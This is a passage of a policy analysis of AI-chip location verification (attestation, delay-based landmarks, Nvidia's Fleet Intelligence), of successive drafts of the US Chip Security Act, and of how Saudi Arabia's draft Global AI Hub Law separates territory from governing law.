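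If someone may have copied the key, the verifier can say only that "a device holding chip X's key" answered, not that chip X did. If the report also passed the firmware check, the verifier can add which firmware the chip was running. Using a map, the verifier can also say that the whole circle lies in Saudi Arabia. Identifying the company, the hall and the governing law would require other evidence.

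Richardson's draft shows how easily a record can blur this distinction. It has separate fields for the country of jurisdiction, whether the machine is in an exclave (a part of a country cut off from the rest), and a nearby machine. The verifier decides what counts as "near", but Richardson generally expects the two machines to be close enough to be in the same jurisdiction. In the Riyadh example, however, machines in two halls on either side of a corridor could be in different jurisdictions.

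The draft also describes how to replace the 300 km radius with a position in a particular rack. An auditor visits the data centre, plugs a cable into the machine, sends it a nonce and receives a signed reply. The auditor then signs a record of the machine's room, cabinet and shelf. Richardson suggests such an audit could remain valid for months, but somebody could move the machine the next day. The verifier also has to trust the auditor instead of the landmark.

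### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia already collects attestation results through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as "opt-in, customer-installed" and said that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026).

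Emerging cloud providers outside the United States must now use the service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Nvidia as saying the requirement is meant to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". If the licensed company in Riyadh rents out its chips, the requirement covers it. The service would apparently still be optional for a company that uses its chips only for its own work.

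The service is free and supports three generations of data-centre chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell (which includes the B200) and Vera Rubin. But Nvidia offers attestation through it only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so a rack of H100s would report serial numbers without signed proof that the chips were genuine. This is a limit of the service, not the chip, since Gu and colleagues studied attestation on an H100.

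The customer installs a program called an agent on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each chip's serial number and unique identifier, the server's public and private network addresses, and readings such as temperature, power use, errors and how busy the chip is. On supported chips, the agent also sends attestation evidence, daily or on demand, to an Nvidia service that returns a pass or fail.

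Customers see the results on a dashboard. BIS also uses the records in audits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but customers can change that period, so an auditor would want a fixed minimum.

Stanciuc describes the tool as letting customers prove where their chips are, but Nvidia's technical pages describe something weaker. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, location is a "Compute Zone", a label that the customer creates and assigns, such as a data centre, state or country. New machines start as "Unassigned". Nvidia's manual for the agent says the operator can set the label when enrolling a server, overwrite it later, clear it, or withdraw the server from the service with one command. A label that reads "Riyadh" therefore records what the operator declared. The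 public network address provides some independent evidence, but an operator can route traffic through another country.

Press reports, including the one from EconoTimes, describe a stronger system that also uses communication delays. The published data list contains no landmark timings or coordinates, but the reports could still be right, because Nvidia's servers could time incoming messages without the agent recording anything. Such a measurement would locate the server running the agent, not the AI chip, unless the chip signed the timed challenge. A daily pass from the attestation service doesn't establish that it did.

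Nvidia could probably build the stronger version. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that company representatives privately told a member of Congress that chip tracking was feasible. Until Nvidia documents how it links timing to attestation, a Fleet Intelligence record is better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location.

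### Who controls the root of trust and the landmarks

Every attestation of an Nvidia chip depends on Nvidia's root certificate. A customer can run the verification software on its own machine, which is the default in Nvidia's *Command Reference*, but the documented sources for reference values and revocation checks are Nvidia's servers. Even Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks several kinds of hardware, forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia and returns no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable.

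Nvidia is a US company and must follow BIS rules. If the United States and the state whose law governs the Riyadh hall disagreed about the rack, the technical evidence would depend on a company that one side regulates.

Nvidia could revoke a genuine chip's certificate, and the chip would then fail every check that consulted the revocation records. The chip could still compute, but customers who require attestation before sending confidential data would refuse to use it. Nvidia could also certify a key it had never put into a chip, which would let another device pass as chip X. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has done either for political reasons, and a false certificate would badly damage its business. But Saudi Arabia could not detect a false certificate from the signed replies alone.

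A chip's owner can only lengthen a delay, but a landmark's operator can record a 50 ms reply as 2 ms. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to run the landmarks, and they warn that anyone who gains control of one can falsify the measurements.

States could share the landmarks more easily than the root. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a whole landmark network, so any government involved could afford a few servers around Riyadh. The United States, Saudi Arabia and the state whose law governs the hall could each run a landmark and send their own challenges. Each could check the signatures with Nvidia's public root certificate and wouldn't have to trust the others' clocks, though all three would still have to trust Nvidia's certificates.

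Fingerprints might eventually reduce that dependence. Saudi officials could measure each chip when it arrived and compare later readings with that record, without using an Nvidia key. The evidence that this would work is still thin. Alpay and Alpay's method told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but they were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. A registry would have to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model. Tee and Happel report re-identification accuracy of up to 100%, but only in small-scale tests.

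Shared landmarks wouldn't settle a dispute over what data the operator must disclose. Fleet Intelligence sends network addresses and detailed usage readings to a US company, and US government audits use its records. If the law governing the hall prohibited that disclosure, the operator would have to break either that law or Nvidia's requirement. A system that only verified location could avoid much of the conflict by sending the landmark just the signed reply and the certificates needed to check it. The landmark would record the time itself and wouldn't need usage data.

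## What the Chip Security Act and rival proposals would require

Nvidia's tracking requirement for overseas cloud providers is company policy, which Nvidia could drop. The Chip Security Act would replace it with a legal duty by making the US Commerce Department, which includes BIS, require a means of detecting smuggled chips. Its sponsors have rewritten the bill several times since May 2025. The original required location verification, but later versions require a mechanism that can verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Measuring a chip's location can establish only part of this.

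### The bill's status in December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and leads it with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute that replaced the bill's whole text. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42 to 0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists no later action on the bill.

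Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted an amendment to do this in June. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Huizenga's chip amendment may never have reached the floor. In the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, the entry under his name concerns missile technology for the AUKUS partners, Australia and Britain.

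The Senate bill's managers planned to add the Chip Security Act through a package of agreed changes, according to *Tech* (2026), a July news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The item describes the Act only as requiring businesses to track their AI chips abroad. It does not specify whether the Senate text follows the House committee's wording, or what chips, deadlines, mechanisms and reporting duties the text contains.

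On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last important holdout, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and would probably release the combined text within days. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was still a bill. It had a good chance of becoming law, but its wording in the combined text was not yet public.

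Two other bills are in the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Both are meant to limit what China can buy or make, while the Chip Security Act is meant to locate chips that have already left the United States.

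### Three versions of the requirement

The table compares three texts: the May 2025 bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025); the March 2026 substitute, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026); and the June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). "Commerce" means the Secretary of Commerce, and all deadlines run from the day the measure becomes law.

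| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Enable reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern, as far as practicable | The same, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | Recommendations in 210 days, proposed rules in 270 days, final rules in one year |
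| Permitted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, with no list of examples | About four options, including site audits and timing | Site audits, company statements, timing, or anything else that Commerce finds convincing |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The rules must require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that there has been no illegal diversion | The rules may require such a report |

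The main change came between August 2025 and March 2026. An August draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), already allowed a year instead of 180 days and required a mechanism that "permits location verification" instead of one that implements it. But it kept all three grounds for a report, including a chip in the hands of the wrong user. It also accepted an unlisted mechanism only if it could verify a chip's location "with significant confidence". By June, an unlisted mechanism had to show that nobody had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

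One permitted mechanism is enough to comply. The June list joins its options with "or", and Rehman reads the March list the same way, with Commerce choosing among the options. Commerce could therefore implement the Act without anyone timing a chip's responses. On the day of the March vote, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said the bill would work by "implementing location verification", according to Capitol Releases. That description fits the 2025 bill better than the text his colleagues approved that day.

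Huizenga's amendment uses "attestations" to mean the company statements in the June option, not signed replies from chips. A US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another firm that Commerce trusts would periodically confirm that it can account for all the chips. A US-headquartered company would also have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control over how the chips are operated, repaired and disposed of. This is the only listed option that expressly concerns control.

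Both the 2025 bill and the June amendment cover the advanced chips and computers in control-list categories 3A090 and 4A090. They also cover some entries ending in ".z", which catch products listed for another reason, such as encryption, that also reach the performance limits for advanced chips. The 2025 bill names 3A001.z and 4A003.z. The June amendment names 5A002.z and extends to the related entries, but excludes ordinary central processors, most network switch chips, and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. An H100 or B200 in a Riyadh data hall would fall under both the 2025 bill and the June amendment. Rehman doesn't quote the March definition.

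All three versions in the table initially limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, not on the date when the rules take effect. If the Act became law this month, Commerce could not require a method perfected in mid-2027 until the later round of "enhanced" mechanisms. Timing-based verification on existing chips probably qualifies, since Nvidia already has the software, but recognising a chip by its physical fingerprint probably doesn't, because researchers have tested it only on a small scale.

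### Why a location doesn't establish an illegal diversion

The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce designates. China is under such an embargo and Saudi Arabia is not. To find that a chip has been illegally diverted to one of these countries, an investigator has to know:

- where the chip is, or has been;
- whether that country was a destination of concern at the time;
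- what place, recipient, use and dates the chip's licence or other authorisation allowed;
- whether the movement broke those terms.

A timing check can supply only the first item. The second comes from a published list, and the others come from licences, contracts and shipping records, and sometimes from a court's reading of them.

The US still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, as Faisal notes. Suppose BIS licensed one H200 for a Chinese buyer and another for the company in Riyadh, and both chips reply to a landmark server in Shanghai within a millisecond. The two measurements are identical, but only the second chip is somewhere it has no permission to be. Attestation shows which chip is which, but someone still has to match that identity to a licence.

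The AI Overwatch Act would make this easier for the newest chips. If nobody could lawfully sell Blackwell chips to China, a B200 that a location check placed in Shanghai would almost certainly have got there illegally, and an investigator would hardly need to check its licence. That inference would hold only while the ban lasted, and it would not apply to H200s that the US government continued to license.

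Showing that a chip is not in a destination of concern is simpler, because this depends only on the chip's current location, whatever its legal status. Besides China, the listed destinations include Iran and Iraq, which both begin less than 650 km from Riyadh. A reply from the Riyadh rack in just under 20 ms would exclude China but not Iran or Iraq. To exclude every destination of concern, the rack would have to answer within a few milliseconds, which a well-connected data hall near the landmark can do.

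Even then, "has been illegally diverted" covers the past as well as the present, and a fast reply from Riyadh in December doesn't rule out that the chip was in a Chinese data centre in October.

### What would trigger a report

The change in wording affects what BIS would learn about the Riyadh rack. The last column assumes that Commerce chooses to require reports.

| What happens to the rack | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
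|---|---|---|
| Smugglers take it to Shanghai | Report, once the licence holder has credible information | Report, once the mechanism fails to rule out illegal diversion |
| The company moves it to Dubai without permission | Report, because the location is wrong | No report, unless Commerce has designated the United Arab Emirates |
| The company hands it to the tenant next door | Report, because the user is wrong | No report |
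| It stops answering a timing check | Report only with credible information that it has moved, changed users or been tampered with | Report, after reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism |
| Another state's law starts to govern the hall | No report | No report |

The later wording suits timing better in one respect, because failure to confirm a chip's location is enough to trigger the duty to report. The 2025 duty might never apply to a chip that stops responding, since the licence holder would have no credible information about where it has gone. Under the later wording, the owner can't avoid a report by unplugging the chip and claiming ignorance.

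The later wording is much weaker on changes of user. Handing chips to a neighbouring tenant may still break existing US rules, because the June text leaves BIS's other powers intact, but the new mechanism wouldn't have to detect it. *Action Alert* (2026), which the lobbying group FDD Action published three weeks before the committee vote, told members of Congress that the bill would help stop smuggling to unauthorised countries "and end-users", but the later wording contains little to support the claim about end-users.

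The June text tells Commerce to look for mechanisms that reveal whether a chip has been illegally diverted "or accessed", but the binding requirement that follows omits "or accessed". Commerce may also verify who owns exported chips and where they are, and may keep a record of each chip's location and user. The text doesn't require it to do either, so what BIS learned about users would depend on how Commerce chose to use these powers.

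### Governing law and zones under foreign law

The May 2025 bill, the August 2025 draft, the June 2026 amendment and the clauses of the March substitute that Rehman quotes all sort chips by the country where they are physically located, their licensed user or both. None of them mentions which law governs a data centre, or zones in one country that operate under another country's law.

The closest provision is in the June amendment. When Commerce proposes its rules, it must clarify how they apply "in nations with data localization laws or data privacy laws", and offer flexibility where those laws require a new approach. Data localisation laws restrict the transfer of data out of a country. The drafters evidently had in mind a country with one set of such laws. In the Riyadh hall, Saudi law might allow the operator to send location records to the United States while the foreign law governing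 the hall forbade it, or the other way round. The amendment has no rule for which law would count.

The definition of a destination of concern has a similar gap. If Saudi Arabia allowed a zone near Riyadh to operate under Chinese law, a chip there would still be in Saudi Arabia, and a fast reply to a Riyadh landmark would show that it was in no listed country. The chip would pass the Act's own test, though other US controls on Chinese companies would still apply. Commerce can add a "country" to the list but may not be able to add a zone, so its only clear option would be to designate all of Saudi Arabia.

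Commerce has some room to address this through its rules, because the June amendment lets it require different mechanisms "by geographical region and by party". For instance, it could accept a timing check from an ordinary Saudi data centre but require site audits from any operator in a foreign-law zone. However, the text doesn't require Commerce to distinguish between the two, and a timing check wouldn't reveal the difference.

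### What detection would cost

The best comparison of methods is still the 2026 CSET study, which simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In all of them, timing-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a timing network costs $10 million a year and reveals 1,000 diverted chips, or $10,000 per chip. If an inspection visit also costs $10,000, inspectors have to find an average of one diverted chip per visit to match it. That would be easy if smugglers took whole racks from a few known sites, but hard if inspectors had to search hundreds of honest data centres for each dishonest one. A timing system can check every connected chip at little extra cost.

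The result strongly supports including timing among the permitted mechanisms. But the ten million scenarios are combinations of assumptions rather than observations, and if all of them left out some way of cheating, running more would not reveal it. "Detected" can also mean different things for inspections and timing. Inspectors who find a chip know where it is, while a timing system may establish only that a chip has stopped answering from where it should be. Inspectors might also discover from the company's records that the wrong user has a chip.

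Avellar and Grunewald cite a cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network, which is about 0.6% to 2.8% of the budget requested for BIS for 2027. The cost per chip would be $25 to $125 a year across the 100,000 or so chips that Nvidia's service already covers, and would fall as more chips were added. The servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly worth at least 200 times the network's annual cost.

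These figures cover only the landmarks. Chip makers would also have to write and maintain secure firmware, data centres would have to open their firewalls to the challenges, and investigators would have to follow up failed checks. The follow-up could easily cost the most. If one in a thousand chips that had not been diverted failed its checks in a given year, a million such chips would produce 1,000 false leads. The June amendment requires Commerce to analyse the costs before it proposes any rules, but does not cap those costs.

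### The arguments for and against

Supporters first point to the scale of smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast argued that if the United States exports advanced chips at all, it needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar case in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* and presents the three chip bills as complementary. Moolenaar added that making American chips harder to steal would protect American jobs.

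Chip companies have opposed the bill, but they can no longer easily argue that tracking is impossible. Nvidia privately told Foster that it was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America relayed on 12 November 2026. Foster co-leads the bill, so the story helps his side, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. Less than three weeks later, the company made its own tracking software compulsory for overseas cloud providers. Nvidia's reported concession covers only tracking. Deciding whether a diversion was illegal would require different software, which nobody has demonstrated.

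Security is a more serious objection. A timing check needs a route for outside messages into a data centre and software or firmware to answer them, and an attacker can probe both. Critics also worry about kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. They had some reason to, because the 2025 bill required Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The June amendment drops that requirement. It also provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a permitted area), a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

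That addresses the fear of kill switches fairly well, but only partly addresses the fear of new weaknesses. The August 2025 draft ruled out mechanisms that would "undermine" cybersecurity, and the added word "meaningfully" leaves room to argue about how much risk is acceptable. A customer with very sensitive work might prefer site audits, which need no new route through the firewall, and the amendment allows Commerce to accept them.

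The 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification", meaning ways of checking what a chip is computing. The June text no longer mentions it, although Commerce may still examine any method it considers appropriate. The omission is a loss because checking workloads is one of the few technical methods that could produce evidence about a chip's end use, though it would intrude much more on customers than checking locations.

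The bill addresses privacy through a clause on data laws and an instruction that Commerce prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity, but the instruction applies only to the enhanced mechanisms that may come later. For the first set of mechanisms, the drafters relied mostly on consultation with industry and outside experts. Foreign customers who don't want a US agency to know where their chips are, or who is using them, wouldn't learn how much they must disclose until the rules are issued.

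In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued on trade grounds for a defence bill without additions that would harm the AI chip industry. Landmarks cost too little to do much harm, but customers' distrust could do more, because a buyer who dislikes American tracking may choose a foreign chip without it. The June amendment addresses this concern with a yearly assessment of foreign competition and a power to waive the requirements, but the waiver is narrow. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers have failed to deal with competing foreign chips.

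Supporters have a better reply, which is that tracking might make more exports possible. The 2025 bill anticipated "streamlined and larger shipments" to partners once chips carried security mechanisms. Under the June amendment, Commerce would recommend where it could relax controls on such chips. For a Saudi buyer that needs a licence for every rack, easier exports could far outweigh the inconvenience of tracking. But Commerce would only be making recommendations, and Congress has not promised to act on them.

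China's government objects to the whole package, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), which reported its reaction in July after news that the Senate would include the three bills. The supply chain objection applies much more directly to the MATCH Act, which would restrict equipment sales, than to a location check on chips that the United States has already allowed abroad.

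Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware out or bring borrowed hardware in. This objection seems right, but Commerce could address it in the rules, since an audit at an unpredictable time each year is still periodic in the ordinary sense. Location checks based on timing have an advantage here because a landmark can send a challenge at any moment.

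Rehman also objects to the deadlines, and assumes that lawmakers lengthened them under pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies. If the June text became law in mid-December 2026, Commerce's recommendations would be due in July 2027 and the first requirements in December 2027. The 2025 bill, if enacted on the same date, would have required location verification by June 2027. Enhanced mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, with two years for the assessment and two more for the requirement. The later versions also say only that Commerce "may" impose these mechanisms, where the 2025 bill said "shall". Commerce could act before any of these deadlines, and Rehman urges voters to press it to do so.

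## How the Saudi draft law separates ground from governing law

The Chip Security Act sorts chips by country, while Saudi Arabia has proposed letting data centres on its territory operate under other countries' laws. Its Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates telecoms and data centres, opened the ten-page draft Global AI Hub Law for comment from 14 April to 14 May 2025. CST (2025) presented the draft as a way to attract investment in data centres and AI. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, points out that "AI" appears only in the draft's title. The articles deal mainly with who may host data in Saudi Arabia and under whose law.

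The draft calls such a data centre a hub. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub is either a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia or a "physically isolated and clearly demarcated" section of one. Foreign law could therefore apply to only part of a building.

### Still a draft at the end of 2026

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide online in May 2026, describes it as still a draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a July review by an advisory firm, lists nine new Saudi policies, guidelines and consultations on AI and data, but not the hub law. No report of its enactment seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

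The final wording could differ from the April 2025 draft, whose provisions are the ones discussed below.

### Private, extended and virtual hubs

If Greece kept a copy of its tax records in Riyadh, on servers it ran itself, those servers would be a private hub under Greek law. A German cloud company in the same building could serve its subscribers from an extended hub under German law, if Germany and Saudi Arabia had agreed to it. A Saudi company there could rent computing to a Japanese retailer from a virtual hub, and Japanese law would govern the retailer's data.

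Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), which goes through the draft article by article, and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describe much the same structure as Clyde & Co:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The guest country | A company approved by the Saudi authorities | An approved service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
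| Users | The guest country alone | The operator and its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Agreements needed | A bilateral agreement between the two states | A bilateral agreement and an agreement with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and of the foreign state, but no bilateral agreement |
| Foreign law that applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the designated foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |

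The accounts differ on who would use an extended hub. O'Connell says it would host data for a guest country, while Clyde & Co says the operator would host data for itself or its subscribers. CST's announcement supports the second reading, since CST aims this model at AI and cloud companies that want to host customers from around the world.

In an extended hub, the governing law is set for the whole hall, so if a Brazilian bank subscribed to the German company's service, German law would govern what the bank kept there. A virtual hub sets the law for each customer, so the bank and the Japanese retailer could use the same provider under different laws.

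The operator's nationality doesn't show which law governs a hub either. Singh (2025) says in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* that the operator of an extended hub may be local or foreign, so a Saudi company could run one under German law. In a virtual hub, the service provider designates the foreign law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. If the Saudi authorities had approved both states, the provider might be able to choose between Irish and US law for a customer incorporated in Ireland but domiciled in the United States.

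### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into the powers to make rules, to judge disputes and to enforce decisions. A state can forbid its citizens to take bribes abroad, and its courts can try them when they come home. But its police can't arrest them in another country without that country's permission, a limit the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the 1927 *Lotus* case.

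"Governing law" describes only the first power. The draft divides all three differently for each type of hub:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making rules | The guest country, for what it hosts | The guest country, for the hosted data and probably the operator's services | The designated foreign state for customer content, Saudi Arabia for the rest |
| Judging | Probably the guest country, on terms set by the bilateral agreement | Depends on the bilateral agreement | Courts of the designated foreign state for customer content, Saudi courts for the rest |
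| Enforcing on the ground | Saudi authorities, but only in emergencies or as the agreement allows | As in a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | Saudi authorities, who help to carry out foreign orders |

The virtual hub shows the division most clearly. As quoted by Pinsent Masons, the draft places customer content under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the designated state's courts and authorities. Suppose a Japanese court orders the provider in Riyadh to hand over the retailer's files. The provider can comply by copying and sending them, without any official entering the hall. If it refuses, Japan can't send its own police and needs Saudi help.

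O'Connell says that foreign courts could order a provider to produce, disclose or preserve content, and that the Saudi authorities would help enforce orders that are "final and executable". But courts often issue preservation orders early in an investigation, before any final ruling, to keep data from being lost. If "final" has its usual meaning, the Saudi authorities might not help enforce these orders until after the data is lost.

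Al Tamimi says the foreign authorities have their own enforcement powers over customer content. They could fine the retailer in Japan, but O'Connell's account of how the orders would take effect suggests that only Saudi officials could use force in the hall.

Saudi Arabia would also keep the power to override the foreign courts' exclusive jurisdiction. It could "take action" if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content might harm the Kingdom "or any other state", or interfere in another state's affairs. This would cover a cyberattack run from a rented server in Riyadh against a third country. It might also cover much else, because the Saudi authorities would be the first to judge what counts as harmful.

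Saudi Arabia gives up the most in a private hub. Greece would employ the people who run the servers, so it could carry out its own decisions about the data without asking Saudi officials. But even if the agreement kept Saudi police out, Greek police couldn't arrest a technician in Riyadh for stealing a chip unless Saudi Arabia had agreed to that as well.

The division of authority over extended hubs is still uncertain. Al Tamimi says the private-hub provisions would apply unless the parties agreed otherwise. CMS finds the wording on privileges unclear, and Singh expects less than full diplomatic protection. An export official who knew only that a rack was in an extended hub would need to read that hub's bilateral agreement to learn what each state could do there.

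### Why a hub is not foreign soil

Lawyers and journalists often call these hubs data embassies, which encourages confusion about territory because a traditional embassy remains part of the host country's territory. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes an embassy's premises inviolable, which means the host's officials may not enter without consent. But it transfers no territory, and it requires diplomats to respect the host's laws. Ashurst's *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* mistakenly treats traditional embassies as part of the originating country's territory, and says the hubs would have the same status.

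An English court decided the point in *Radwan v Radwan* in 1972. An Egyptian man had divorced his wife by a declaration at the Egyptian consulate in London, and English law would recognise the divorce only if he had obtained it outside the British Isles. The judge held that the consulate was in England, so the declaration didn't count as an overseas divorce.

A Greek hub in Riyadh would likewise be in Saudi Arabia. If a chip there responds to a Riyadh landmark within 2 ms, the verifier is right to record it as on Saudi territory, whatever law governs the hall. A rack moved across the corridor into the hub would still be in Saudi Arabia, so the hub is not literally "foreign soil".

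The embassy comparison fits private hubs fairly well, because they depend on an agreement between states and on keeping the host's officials out. It fits virtual hubs badly, because there the host's law gives way for customer content, but its officials keep the power to enforce. In an embassy, the host's law still applies, but its officials can't go in to enforce it.

### Precedents in Luxembourg and Bahrain

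Private and virtual hubs both have precedents. For private hubs, it is a treaty Estonia and Luxembourg signed in June 2017, which let Estonia keep copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg state data centre in case of a cyberattack or invasion at home. The two governments borrowed the idea of inviolable premises from the Vienna Convention but wrote a separate agreement, because a room of servers isn't a diplomatic mission. Estonia controls the systems and the data, although the room is in Luxembourg. A Saudi private hub would work in much the same way.

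Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 is closer to the virtual hub. It applies a foreign customer's home law to content the customer keeps in a Bahraini data centre and recognises the jurisdiction of the home state's courts over that content, without requiring a foreign government to run anything in Bahrain. Ashurst overlooks this law when it calls the Saudi draft the first legal framework for such data centres. CMS makes the narrower and safer claim that Saudi Arabia would be the first G20 country with a comprehensive framework.

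Neither precedent resembles the extended hub, where a private company could serve customers from anywhere under a foreign law that covers the whole hall. This is the draft's most novel part and may be the most important for AI chips, because large cloud companies buy so many. The precedents also don't help with questions about scarce, export-controlled hardware. Estonia, for example, wanted a safe place for its records, and the servers that hold them are replaceable.

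### What the foreign law would govern

The foreign law clearly covers the hosted data in all three types of hub. Whether it covers services, staff, premises and hardware depends on the type of hub.

Singh says that in a private hub, the guest country's law would apply to all hosted data, applications and systems. CMS lists infrastructure among the things a private hub hosts. Both descriptions are broad enough to include AI chips. Pinsent Masons also quotes a provision for "appropriate immunities and privileges" that would extend to staff, premises, communications, data and the "technology stack". The bilateral agreement would set the details.

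Immunity doesn't by itself change the governing law, though. A diplomat has to obey the host country's speed limits, even though the local courts can't punish them for speeding. A technician in the Greek hub might similarly have duties under Saudi law that no Saudi court could enforce, and a rack of chips might be immune from seizure by Saudi officials but still be subject to Saudi law.

For example, courts normally decide who owns a movable object by the law of the place where it was when it changed hands. If Greece sold a rack in its private hub to the tenant next door, Saudi property law would normally decide whether the tenant had become the owner, because the hub is on Saudi territory. This would be true even if Greek law governed every file on the servers. The two states could agree on a different rule, but they would have to do so in writing.

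Accounts of the extended hub differ on what the guest country's law covers. Clyde & Co says it governs the operator's services. Singh mentions it only in connection with the data, and says the operator manages the infrastructure under a regulatory agreement. Al Tamimi says operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless they have a specific exemption, which is one clue to where the foreign law stops. On that reading, German law might govern how the German company runs its service inside the hall, while Saudi law governs its office and its warehouse.

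That line would matter a lot for a chip's history, because the company would order its servers, clear them through customs and store them before any entered the hub. Saudi law would govern each of those steps, and would apply again if the company took a server out of the hub for repair or resale.

Foreign law covers less in a virtual hub than in any other type of hub. Singh says that virtual hubs stay under Saudi regulation and that the customer's home law applies to the handling of data. The provider is a Saudi company, so Saudi law would ordinarily cover its technicians, building and supplier contracts.

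### Does the rule on customer content reach the chip?

According to Pinsent Masons, the draft defines customer content as software, applications, data, text, audio, video or images that a customer or its end users store, transmit or process through the hub. An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are data and so fit the definition. The program that runs the model, the questions people send to it and the answers it produces also fit. If a Saudi resident used the Japanese retailer's chatbot, Japanese law would apparently govern the conversation.

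The chip is equipment that stores and processes customer content, not customer content itself, and it usually belongs to the provider or to a company that leases it to the provider. When a B200 runs the retailer's model, Japanese law governs the weights in its memory, but the B200 itself remains under Saudi law.

Foreign law could still affect the chip indirectly. If Japanese law prohibited a certain use of personal data, the provider couldn't lawfully run that job for the retailer on any chip in the hub. A preservation order could go further, because a chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off or another job overwrites them. The provider would have to keep the chip powered and avoid overwriting that memory until it had copied the contents. But both restrictions concern the content, so a Japanese court couldn't use this rule to decide who owned the chip or whether the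 provider could sell it.

The records used in location verification also seem to fall outside the definition, because a chip's serial number, its signed reply to a landmark and the time the reply took don't come from the customer. Even if the customer's home law prohibited sending its data to the United States, the provider could probably still send those records to Nvidia or BIS, as long as Saudi law allowed it. Usage readings are a less clear case, because a detailed record of how busy a chip was can reveal something about the customer's work.

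In a private hub, an operator would probably need the guest country's permission to respond to a landmark at all, because that country's law would cover the systems as well as the data, and the immunities might cover communications.

### When customers from two states share a chip

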